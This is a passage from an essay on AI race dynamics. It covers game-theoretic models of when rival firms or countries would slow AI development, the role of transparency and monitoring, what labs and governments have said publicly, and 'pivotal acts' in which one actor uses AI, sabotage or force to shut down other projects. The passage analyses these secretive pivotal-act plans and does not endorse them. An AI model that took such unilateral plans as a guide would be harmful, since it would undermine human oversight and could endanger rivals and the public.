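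The model's formulas show how dangerous racing must be before profit alone would favor restraint. Suppose two equally advanced firms increase their profits by 20 percent a year at full speed, and safety research can support only half that speed. Slowing to that pace lowers their profit growth by 10 percentage points a year, so it leaves them better off only if racing would bring a risk of disaster equivalent to at least about 10 percent a year. Most people would want firms to slow down at a much lower risk, but the model assumes that the firms care only about their own profits.

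Fudenberg and Koh also considered firms that can hide their internal capabilities for a fixed time, and found that hiding made pacing harder to sustain. If the agreed pace is half of full speed, a firm that can hide its work for six months can gain three months of full-speed progress before its rival can respond. If it can hide its work for only one month, it gains about two weeks. In this model, transparency makes restraint easier because a firm that sees its rival speed up can do the same.

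*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries, each tempted to make a secret advance that would benefit it later. Monitoring limits that temptation. But the paper counts only the resources that monitoring uses, and leaves out the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspections will show an enemy where to attack.

Recent models also differ on whether fear of a shared disaster would slow anyone down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision because the fear of coming second dominates, much as it did in yefreitor's one-risk game. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) allows the damage from losing control to outweigh the benefit of winning, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, so a country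 whose rival has paused would gain by racing only if the catastrophe were less than about 5.7 times as bad as a safe win would be good. A government could argue for a moratorium openly, because the argument becomes stronger when rivals believe it too.

These models suggest that openness helps when rivals can respond to what they learn and expect to deal with each other again. Builders of shared defenses could expect both conditions to hold. A successful pivotal act would leave rivals unable to respond, so the one-time race modeled by Armstrong and colleagues is probably a better guide to how openness would affect a pivotal act.

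### What laboratories and governments have said

Public statements in 2025 and 2026 were more about slowing AI, or denying it to rivals, than about using AI to shut down other people's projects. Demis Hassabis joined Sam Altman and Elon Musk in supporting Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown, according to Fudenberg and Koh, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies.

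Amodei's three steps and the companies' White House accord both limit how companies develop their own AI, but neither includes a promise not to use AI against another developer's project. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the accord as a question of how fast companies go, which seems the right reading. OpenAI's 2018 charter went further in one respect, promising that if a careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping.

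Amodei hopes that democratic intelligence services will weaken autocracies from the inside. He does not mention AI laboratories in that context, but Chinese officials might not find that reassuring. Washington's chip restrictions and its stated aim of global dominance in AI are not an endorsement of a pivotal act, since it could pursue that aim by building better products. Colby denied that Washington wanted to strangle China, but he did not address the idea of a pivotal act.

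The most open discussion of stopping other people's AI has come from analysts, such as Hendrycks and Khoja, and MIRI's treaty writers. In their proposals, governments would act and could use ordinary sabotage or missiles. These analysts can argue for this in public because the threat only works if rivals know about it.

This record can't show whether any laboratory or government privately favors or has rejected a pivotal act. A public rejection would be easy to make insincerely, so rivals should not give it much weight. It could still be useful inside a company, because an employee who discovered a secret plan could report that the company had broken its promise.

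Nobody could carry out a pivotal act openly against rivals able to resist, because announcing it would give them time to hide, attack or start their own race. Secrecy would improve the chances of success while it lasted, but it would make rivals suspicious of every leading laboratory and make discovery more dangerous. The closest version that supporters of a pivotal act can pursue in public is a treaty that allows member states to use force.

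Builders of defensive services can be open about their purpose and the number and type of their defenses. They would have to keep some locations and test results secret, but rivals would accept this secrecy more easily if they had the same defenses and had helped decide what to hide. A country that built alone could also announce its plan, but the announcement might start the arms buildup that the plan was meant to prevent.
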